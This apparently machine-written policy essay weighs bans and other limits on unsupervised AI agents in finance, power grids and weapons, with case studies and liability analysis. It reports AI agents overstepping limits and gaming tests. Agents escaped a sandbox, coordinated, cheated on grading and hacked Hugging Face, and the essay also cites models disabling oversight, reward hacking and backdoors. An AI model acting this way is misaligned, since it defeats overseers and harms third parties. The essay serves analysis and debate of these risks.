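# Banning or restricting autonomous AI agents in trading, power grids and weapons

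## What would a ban cover, and what already runs without a human?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through software or machines. Some lawmakers, researchers and campaigners want to ban agents from acting without human supervision in finance, critical infrastructure such as power grids, and military decisions. Many of them also want an authority independent of the operator to hold a kill switch, which is a prepared way to halt, slow or isolate a system quickly.

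Few proposals cover trading, power grids and weapons together, and most address only one part. Lukhanyo Sikwebu, who runs a media company, covered all three in an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2025). He called for mandatory kill switches in any AI with the power to "move capital, darken cities or wage war", but did not say who would control them. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) makes a more specific proposal. A professional, such as a grid engineer or a compliance officer, would have to approve any agent action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA could suspend an agent that caused trouble. The proposal does not mention the armed forces.

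Other proposals are narrower. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ban on autonomous weapons in July 2026, as Hale reported in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (2026). The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill on high-stakes uses of AI by the US military. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation, has drafted non-binding practices for banks and other financial firms. According to DW, the AI Kill Switch Act, one of several shutdown bills, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model, whether or not the model is connected to markets, grids or weapons.

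### Agents and fixed automation

Machines acted without people in trading, power grids and weapons long before anyone built an AI agent. These machines are fixed automation, meaning devices or programs that carry out rules written in advance.

A simple trading algorithm splits an order to sell a million shares into equal slices and sells one slice a minute. A trading agent would start from a goal, such as cutting a fund's exposure to oil by Friday as cheaply as possible. It would choose what to trade and when, and would revise both when the news changed. On a power grid, a protection relay opens a circuit breaker when the current passes a preset value. A grid agent would have to keep every line within its limits overnight, and could raise one generator's output, lower another's or disconnect customers to do it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode can fire at any object that enters a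 set zone above a set speed and returns no friendly identification signal. An agent running the battery would have orders to protect an airfield with the forty interceptors left, and would rank the incoming objects, treat some as decoys and hold missiles back for later.

A person set the purpose in every one of these cases, but the cases differ in who worked out the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. An engineer can tell from a relay's setting what it should do at any current, but nobody can list an agent's actions in the same way. An agent may also enlist other AI systems as assistants and make payments or start transactions directly.

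Fixed automation can still be dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software in each plane relied on a single faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. The software followed rules that engineers had written, and a ban on unsupervised agents would not affect software of that sort.

How much else a ban would leave in place depends on how it defines an agent. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) follows an older textbook usage in which a thermostat is the simplest kind of agent, so a ban using that definition would cover every relay on the grid. Senator Mark Warner's letter on financial services (Senator Warner's office, 2026) describes agents more narrowly and includes learning from past interactions, which some trading agents may not do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*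 (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which is closest to the definition most of the proposals need.

A treaty on autonomous weapons and a ban on military AI agents would cover different but overlapping sets of systems. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An air-defence battery in automatic mode fits that definition even though it contains no AI model. An agent that plans supply convoys makes military decisions but is not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't select or attack targets.

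### One action under three kinds of supervision

For example, a grid agent's plan might include cutting power to an industrial estate for half an hour to stop an overloaded line from tripping and shifting its load onto neighbouring lines.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each consequential action before it happens. The engineer on shift sees the request on her screen, and the breaker stays closed until she accepts it. If she is on the phone and can't respond, the estate keeps its power, but the line may trip.

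With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The agent sends the command, perhaps after a ninety-second delay, and the engineer can cancel it. If she is on the telephone and doesn't cancel it, the estate loses power.

An agent is unsupervised if its consequential actions take effect without a person approving them, or watching and able to stop them. On a power grid, for example, an unsupervised agent might open a breaker, and the operator would find out afterwards from the log or from the owner of an affected factory.

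The first two arrangements differ in practice in what happens when the person does nothing. Human oversight can also weaken under both. An engineer who is nominally on the loop cannot stop a command that takes effect in a twentieth of a second, so the agent is in fact unsupervised. With approval, Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will at some point stop judging for themselves and rubber-stamp what the AI proposes.

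The same agent can also need different levels of supervision for different actions. It might need the engineer's consent to disconnect an estate, but not to make a small change to a transformer setting. A ban would therefore have to specify which actions count as consequential.

In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three Ukrainian civilians, in a strike that shows how hard it can be to separate human decisions from autonomous ones. People had programmed the drone to fly to the area, but its onboard AI reportedly selected the object to hit, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion article that draws on *New York Times* reporting. The drone could operate without components for remote piloting, so it is hard to see how a person could have confirmed the final choice. The rest of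 the account comes from Ukrainian investigators and from experts who examined the wreckage, and nobody outside the Russian forces knows what instructions the software carried. A defender of the weapon could still say that a human decided, because a human chose the area, but most people who want a ban are concerned with who chooses the object.

### How autonomous is "fully autonomous"?

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face grade agents on a five-level scale, based on how much of a program's execution the model controls. They illustrate each level with a line of code, and the right-hand column below applies the scale to a trading desk.

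| Level | What the model does | What people still control | On a trading desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Its output has no effect on what the program does next | Everything | Summarises a company's results for a trader to read |
| Router | Picks which of several paths the program takes | How each path works | Sends a client's order to the fast or the slow execution program |
| Tool call | Picks a function and the values to feed it | What functions the program carries out | Picks the size and price of one order |
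| Multi-step agent | Decides which function to run, when, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | Trades, reads the result and trades again from a fixed menu |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing, once it is running | Writes a new trading program and sets it going |

They argue that risk to people rises with each level and that nobody should build the top one, partly for security reasons. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block its contact with third parties. At the top level, the agent writes and runs its own code, which can open breaches its developers did not foresee.

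The scale is useful for understanding agents, but it would work badly as the boundary of a ban because it measures control over a program and leaves out what the program connects to. A multi-step agent limited to four fixed commands sits below the top level, yet it can black out a district if one of those commands opens breakers. A coding agent sits at the top level even on an isolated test machine, where it can do little harm. The scale also leaves out supervision, so a person could be reading and approving every script a top-level agent writes before it runs.

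Researchers use "fully autonomous" to mean different things, which confuses much of this debate. Adewumi and colleagues use a three-level scale. At the first level a system achieves objectives people set, at the second it adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the third it develops its own objectives. They call a system "fully autonomous" only if it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. But they also hold that lethal weapons at the second level, without that oversight, are enough to threaten humanity's existence, which suggests the danger begins before the third level. For Reed and colleagues, full autonomy means only that an AI can make decisions and carry them out without human approval, as a self-driving car does. This definition is plainer and closer to what a ban on unsupervised agents is meant to cover.

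It also treats autonomy as something people grant. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent operates, even when its capabilities and surroundings stay the same. If that is right, a legislature can restrict autonomy without restricting how capable the models become.

### What makes a domain high-stakes

Three properties recur in the case for singling out markets, grids and weapons. The first is speed. The FSB warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", and that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly, as The Star reported in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The second is irreversibility, since deaths can't be undone the way a bank can return a mistaken payment. The third is that harm spreads to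 people who never chose to use the agent.

After reports of stray agents in bank accounts, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that an AI company could compensate one victim in full, but that if agents liquidated hundreds of billions across millions of accounts, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would get nothing. Common Dreams quoted his post in *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*.

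The risks differ by domain. Trading errors happen fast and spread, but much of the damage is financial, and courts and exchanges can undo some of it. Engineers can usually restore power after a blackout, but they can't bring back a patient who died when a ventilator stopped. A single weapons strike may harm only the people at one petrol station, but that harm is irreversible. A delay for human approval may matter little in one domain and be ruinous in another. The list of domains could also grow to include medicine, since the Center for AI Policy names physicians among the people who should have to approve an agent's actions.

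### Four strengths of restriction

An outright ban forbids a kind of system, or a use of it, regardless of safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill in September 2026. It would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, which covers any system that surpasses people in cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Guterres's call on weapons is also for an outright ban.

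Compulsory human approval lets an agent do the work, but a person must approve the final step. It is the core of the Center for AI Policy's plan, and the FSB suggests it for financial transactions above certain thresholds. It is stricter than a ban on unsupervised agents, which would still let an agent act while an engineer only watches. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic".

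Hard limits restrict what an agent can do. Examples include a maximum order size, a list of permitted commands, and a boundary beyond which a drone's weapon will not arm. Their main appeal is that fixed automation can enforce them at machine speed without human supervision. But a limit stops only the actions its designer anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues point out that operations that look safe individually can combine in harmful ways. For example, a thousand trades that are each within the limits can have a combined effect that no one would have approved.

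Licensing requires a system to pass a check before it is deployed. The Sanders and Casar bill would also require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced AI system. Britain already has something close to licensing for self-driving vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whose certification scheme Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) outlines "autonomy certificates", which a third party would issue to describe how an agent behaves. A register is a weaker measure. Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the US Federal Trade Commission keep a register of agent providers, as CyberScoop reported in *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. Certificates may become inaccurate after they are issued, because an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions.

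These measures can't be strictly ranked by severity. A licensing office that refuses every application has imposed a ban, and an approval rule that applies only above a very high threshold restricts almost nothing. A kill switch can be combined with any of these measures.

### What agents do in late 2026

*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now solve complex multistep problems independently and write their own internal code, and that some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Breeden said the length of software task they can complete doubles around every four months, down from every seven. Use lags behind ability. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of respondents from the financial sector were adopting agents, but only 23% were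 scaling them up and the other 29% were running pilots, according to Delo.ua's *Світовий регулятор закликає посилити контроль за ШІ у фінансовій сфері*, which relays a Reuters report. Much of this use is in fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In October, Common Dreams relayed an Axios report that customers of large US banks were giving agents their login details, and that some agents had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from its customers' accounts. Autonomy has gone furthest in war. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) dates what were probably the first autonomous killings to about two years earlier, when ten autonomous drones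 struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. Its source for the claim that AI identified the targets is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in the technology.

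## Why prohibit unsupervised agents instead of only punishing the harm they do?

The law usually lets people use a dangerous tool and makes them pay if it hurts someone. A ban on unsupervised agents would step in before any harm occurred, and would stop careful operators as well as careless ones. The case for it rests on four claims:

- Risk rises as people hand over control.
- The threat of damages deters too little when an agent could do more harm than its operator could pay for.
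- In complex, tightly connected systems, small faults spread before anyone understands them.
- When an agent does harm, it is hard to say who is responsible.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and some of them support milder measures better than they support a ban.

### Does risk rise as people hand over control?

Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They listed fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each would be affected as a model took over more of a program. They concluded that more autonomy means more risk to safety, security and privacy, and brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and assistance. Errors also compound, because an agent that gets a fact wrong early on may carry the mistake through every later step.

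Mitchell and colleagues are reasoning about values here. They did not count accidents at different levels of autonomy, so their analysis doesn't show how steeply the risk rises with autonomy. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. Those computers were fixed automation, so the example supports a human check on any machine whose mistakes could start a war, whether or not it is an agent.

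Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments of varying strength against full autonomy. The strongest rest on problems researchers have already observed. In tests from 2024, frontier models tried to disable oversight controls when their instructions pushed them hard towards a goal. Models also engage in reward hacking, getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Attackers can use a few doctored training examples, sometimes fewer than fifty, to plant a hidden fault in a neural network that otherwise performs normally. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what drove its answer, so a supervisor who reads it may miss the problem.

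Some of the other arguments have little bearing on markets, grids or weapons. Job losses may be a reason to slow automation, but they don't make a blackout more likely. Adewumi and colleagues also cite a rise in AI incidents, from below 100 for about seven years to more than 600 after February 2023. That count relies on media reports and rose sharply a few months after ChatGPT's launch, so it probably reflects wider use and more press attention as well as more danger.

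The case for banning unsupervised agents in high-stakes domains doesn't depend on speculation about superintelligence or about agents that set their own goals. Speculation about superintelligence matters most to two arguments. The argument from existential threat supposes that an AI replaces its assigned goal with one that harms humanity. The argument about AI escaping human control begins with a superintelligence that improves itself until nobody can stop it. Adewumi and colleagues judged in 2025 that this is many years away, if it is possible at all, but the 2024 tests support the argument without any superintelligence. A further argument, that agents might coordinate selfishly and take energy for themselves, mostly concerns systems that set their own goals.

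Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. The most serious is that developers' own safety measures work. More than 100 outside experts tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for weaknesses before its release, and Anthropic reported a 95% cut in harmful outputs after training its models on written principles. Adewumi and colleagues reply that such measures don't guarantee safety. That is true, but nobody demands a guarantee from human engineers either, so they need evidence that the remaining risk is too high.

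Another objection is that human involvement slows progress. Adewumi and colleagues answer that removing people would make them redundant and give them less control over their own lives, but this doesn't settle how much would be lost through delay. Some optimists hope developers can make AI friendly to humanity from the start, but developers already try, and training a model to be helpful can work against training it to be harmless. Others, following Kant, hold that a truly autonomous agent would be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues point out that humans are autonomous too and still wage wars. Still others think an AI could never rationally change its final goal, to which they reply that reconsidering goals is a mark of intelligence.

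In July 2026, hundreds of agents cooperated with one another, and the result was a break-in. This is evidence against the remaining counterargument, that agents could cooperate and avoid interfering with anyone else's goals.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they reached the internet, shared information on an improvised message board, and broke into the company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research organisation METR (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour and found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's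 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) updated its first account of the incident on 28 July to add that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

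Most of this began as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many agents already had the answer that OpenAI's marking software checked for. Some carried on with the attack, which did not raise their scores, because they had read online that the marking was stricter than it was. The agents also noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company might be unauthorised. One agent paused over this, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

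The agents had human overseers, who had several chances to intervene. A team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The security team rebuilt the affected software in early July, and testing resumed before the leaders of that response understood what the message board was for. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. These events weaken the case for relying on supervision alone.

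The breach is strong evidence that agents can exceed their authority, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and reduced its usual safeguards to see what they could do. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private data into a public dataset. METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence, and received a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August only after pointing out gaps.

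None of these agents was running a grid, an exchange or a weapon. A utility would give its agent a narrower task and would have no reason to reduce its safeguards. But OpenAI named an unreachable goal as one of the main causes, and an agent running a grid could easily face one. At times there may be no way to keep every line within its limits, and it matters a great deal whether the agent then stops and calls an engineer or keeps trying other things. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

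### When the operator cannot pay

Even if agents are dangerous, a legislature could let firms run them and make the firms pay for any damage. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compares this approach, known as liability, with safety regulation, which constrains people before any harm occurs. Shavell argues that the choice between them depends on whether a public authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

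*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose an operator spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cost h, the best x for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a risk-neutral operator whose assets, y, are less than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care.

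For example, a trading firm worth $50 million might use an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion in losses to other people. A safeguard costing $500,000 a year would cut that chance to one in 10,000, preventing $1.8 million of expected losses a year, far more than it costs. But the firm can lose only its own $50 million, so the safeguard is worth just $45,000 a year to the firm, which therefore doesn't buy it. The firm would need assets of about $556 million before buying the safeguard made financial sense.

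That example assumes strict liability, under which an operator pays for any harm it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers proper. A firm with more than $500 million in assets would then buy the safeguard, because doing so would free it from liability altogether. The incentive is stronger, but a court has to work out what proper care is. The negligence rule also fails to limit how much of the risky activity an operator does, as Shavell described in *liability for accidents* (2008). An operator that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it could run a thousand carefully built agents when society would be better off with ten. A ban or a cap controls the amount of activity directly.

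Insurance only partly solves this. A firm with few assets has little reason to buy full cover, because much of the premium would pay for losses it wouldn't otherwise bear. And if the insurer can't observe how carefully the firm controls its agents, cover can make the firm less careful. A legislature could instead require operators to hold a minimum level of assets, one of several remedies Shavell lists.

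His conditions lead to different conclusions in each domain. A large bank could pay for most trading errors, but a small fund using a similar agent could not. When many agents sell at once, a victim may also struggle to show whose agent moved the price. In theory, courts can make up for wrongdoers who escape liability by raising damages for those who don't. If only one in four is held liable, that one should pay four times the harm it caused. But raising damages doesn't further deter a firm that already couldn't pay for the harm in full.

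A blackout harms many customers, and most of them may lose less than a lawsuit would cost. A state may well be rich enough to compensate a foreign civilian injured by its army's drone, but the civilian will rarely be able to take that state to court.

Two of the conditions favour liability. Operators and developers usually know more about an agent than a regulator does. Rules are also expensive to write and enforce, whereas liability creates costs only after harm occurs. For that reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues that liability can be the better tool for very unlikely events. This argument is reasonable for rare accidents of ordinary size, but much less persuasive for a rare accident that would bankrupt the operator, because the administrative savings are small compared with the losses that nobody would cover.

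In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell argues that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and liable parties may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. His work supports having some rules in place before an agent does harm, but those rules could equally be a ban, a limit on order size or a requirement to hold more capital.

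### Faults that spread before anyone understands them

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each event follows quickly from the last, leaving people little time to think.

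His leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was manageable, but the operators didn't understand in time how the faults interacted.

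If Perrow is right, punishment will do little to prevent accidents that arise from combinations of faults, because nobody foresees the particular combination. Extra safety devices can make things worse, since they add more parts that can interact. An agent could make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled, because nobody can list its possible actions in advance and it can act faster than staff can follow. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly predictable, so an agent that made a grid's behaviour harder to predict could move it into his most dangerous category. If many firms built their agents on the same model, those agents could all fail in the same way at once.

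The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern fairly well. On 12 May, an agent posted the first entry on the message board, asking other agents for a missing file. Two months later, hundreds of agents were attacking another company. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the software in July, it cleared the board without realizing how important it was, and agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, however, because it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained organisations ran dangerous operations with few accidents. Perrow himself favoured abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought modest improvements would be enough for aircraft and chemical plants. His theory supports prohibition only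 where the possible catastrophe outweighs the benefits, and people would have to judge that separately for each use of an agent.

### Can existing law hold someone responsible?

Suppose a utility buys a grid agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model, and the agent blacks out a town. Reed and colleagues describe why blame is hard to assign along such a chain. The model's developer may know some of its weaknesses but not how the utility will use it. The utility knows its grid but may never learn of the model's weaknesses, because the developer kept them confidential or failed to notice them, or because they appear only when the different parts interact. No company has all the information, so making one answer for everything would hold it responsible for things it neither knew about nor controlled.

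The main reply is that the law has long dealt with faulty machines and careless employees, and could treat agents the same way. This works when the failure is familiar. If a trading firm sets no limit on order size and its agent sends an absurdly large order, a court can hold the firm responsible under existing legal theories. For contracts, Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated system is responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. In a country that adopted this rule, it would be clear who was responsible for many unwanted trades.

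The case for relying on punishment is weaker when an agent does something nobody expected. People's responsibility for their tools and employees depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took, and an operator may truthfully say that it could not have predicted what its agent did. Asking the agent won't settle the matter, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that may not reflect how it reached its decision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has recognised a similar gap in its Mills Review of AI in retail finance.

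But harms that were once unforeseeable can become foreseeable. Since the Hugging Face breach, a firm that gives an agent an impossible task and a possible route to the internet will find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, think firms can still be held accountable when their agents act autonomously. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and assign some responsibility to developers and others in the chain, based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

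A legislature could also make operators strictly liable, as the law already does for some especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. The people in the blacked-out town would then have to prove that the utility's agent caused their losses, but not that the utility was careless. That would remove much of the uncertainty about who must pay, so the difficulty of assigning responsibility is a fairly weak reason for a ban. Operators' limited ability to pay is a stronger reason, because a small company couldn't cover a billion-dollar loss even if it were strictly liable.

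## What can go wrong when AI agents trade, and what stops them today?

There is no documented case of an AI agent crashing a market. The best guide to what could happen is a pair of accidents that US regulators reconstructed almost minute by minute. In both, software following fixed rules carried out its instructions while the people in charge struggled to understand the result.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

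On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the fall in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the order went through.

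That rule is sensible on a calm day, when high volume usually means plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency trading firms, which often hold a position for only seconds, bought many of the first contracts the algorithm sold, then began selling them, largely to one another. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster into a falling market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

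In a simplified model of the feedback, other business produces B contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times. This minute's volume is then B + 0.09mV, where V is last minute's volume. If m is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If m is 12, each minute's volume generates an even larger volume the next minute, and the selling accelerates until something interrupts it. The company's sale took about 20 minutes, whereas it had once needed more than five hours to sell a similar number of contracts.

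At 2:45:28, software at the futures exchange, CME, calculated that waiting orders could set off a further cascade and paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

A separate problem arose in individual shares when many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Some firms then withdrew from the market. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together they removed buyers when they were most needed. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed that evening to cancel them.

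The evidence for the feedback is stronger than the evidence for any single cause, and people still argue about how much blame the large order deserves. CME pointed out that the order made up less than 9% of trading while it was running. In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders.

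A ban on unsupervised agents would not have affected the fund's algorithm, which was fixed automation. An agent instructed to minimize the cost of selling might have done better, since it could have detected that the price was collapsing and waited.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A small installation error caused Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, to lose more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm.

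The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code to take part. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. When the market opened, the flag reactivated Power Peg on the eighth server.

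Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had traded the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

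Knight's staff had opportunities to prevent or limit this. An internal system sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. After trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old code then handled the flagged orders on those servers too, which spread the fault. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to the software sending the orders.

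Knight survived for a time because investors put in $400 million within days. The SEC fined it $12 million.

The Knight case complicates the argument that operators take too little care because other people bear the harm. Knight bore most of the loss itself and had a strong financial reason to prevent it, yet it still made a basic mistake. Having a human on the loop also helped little, because the people watching didn't know what they were seeing. A working order limit would have stopped most of the damage, whether a person or a program was trading.

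### What happens when agents share a model

Engineers at Knight could eventually find the wrong code on a particular server, but when an AI agent fails there may be no wrong line of code to find. The more serious concern is what many agents might do at once.

Suppose 20 firms each run a trading agent, and each agent badly misjudges the market on 5% of days. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly k agents are wrong on the same day is C(20,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k), where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from 20. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 20 gives the chance that at least half are wrong on the same day, which is about 0.000000011. That is roughly one day in 90 million, or one in about 350,000 years of trading.

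If 20 trading agents all copy a model that is wrong on one day in 20, and make the same errors, they are all wrong on the same days. A regulator testing them one at a time would not detect this, because each agent is as reliable as it would be if the agents erred independently.

The agents can be wrong together even if they aren't identical. Suppose a fault in the shared model misleads all 20 agents on 1% of trading days, and on other days they err independently, so that each agent is wrong on 5% of days overall. At least half of them will still be wrong together about once in 100 trading days, or two to three times a year, almost always because of the shared fault.

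Real agents would differ more than copies do because firms would give them different goals, data and limits. Two agents that misread the same news could still trade in opposite directions. Human traders also follow one another, and many funds already use similar risk models. No one has measured how strongly the errors of real trading agents are linked, though this would matter more than their average error rate.

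Agents built on different models could still trade alike if they are trained in similar ways. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding a trading agent with its return divided by the market's volatility, so that it holds less when prices swing more. An agent that keeps its risk constant in this way would cut a $100 million position to $50 million if volatility doubled. Twenty such agents would sell $1 billion between them, which could raise volatility again and prompt more sales. Some funds already follow a fixed rule of this kind, so agents would add to an existing weakness.

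### The case for limiting shared dependence

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) turns the concern about shared models into a mathematical theory. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph is preliminary and reflects only their own views.

They start with the expected harm from one agent, which they define as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by the severity of the harm and by how much the agent can reach. Banks estimate loan losses in much the same way, multiplying the chance of default by the share of the loan they would lose and by the amount owed.

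They then consider a large group of agents built on one model. They mainly measure expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, and show that adding more agents can't lower it below a certain floor. A standard formula for investment portfolios illustrates this. If each of N agents has losses with variance s², and any two agents' losses have correlation r, then the average loss per agent has variance s² × (r + (1 − r)/N). With r at 0.2, the part in brackets is 0.24 for 20 agents and about 0.201 for 1,000. It never falls below 0.2, because adding agents doesn't reduce the risk they share.

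Agents can also affect one another directly. If they defer to other agents' judgments, and defer more when markets are under stress, they can all move together even if they had no shared fault at the start. A firm that protects itself also protects the firms connected to it but gets only part of the benefit, so Nagaraj and Lee expect firms to spend too little on prevention. This is a second reason for regulation, besides the fact that some operators can't afford to pay for the harm they cause.

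Nagaraj and Lee's boldest claim is that only prevention can reduce the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, and that monitoring and intervention cannot. The claim assumes that review can't catch the irreversible action before it happens, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The claim also fits some financial accidents poorly, since exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the Flash Crash. It fits better if a crash bankrupts firms before anyone can undo the trades. All the monograph's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave open how to match the theory to real markets.

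They recommend limiting how many firms depend on any single model. A ban on unsupervised agents would not do this, because twenty supervised agents built on one model would still share its faults, and their supervisors might all find the same mistaken recommendation persuasive.

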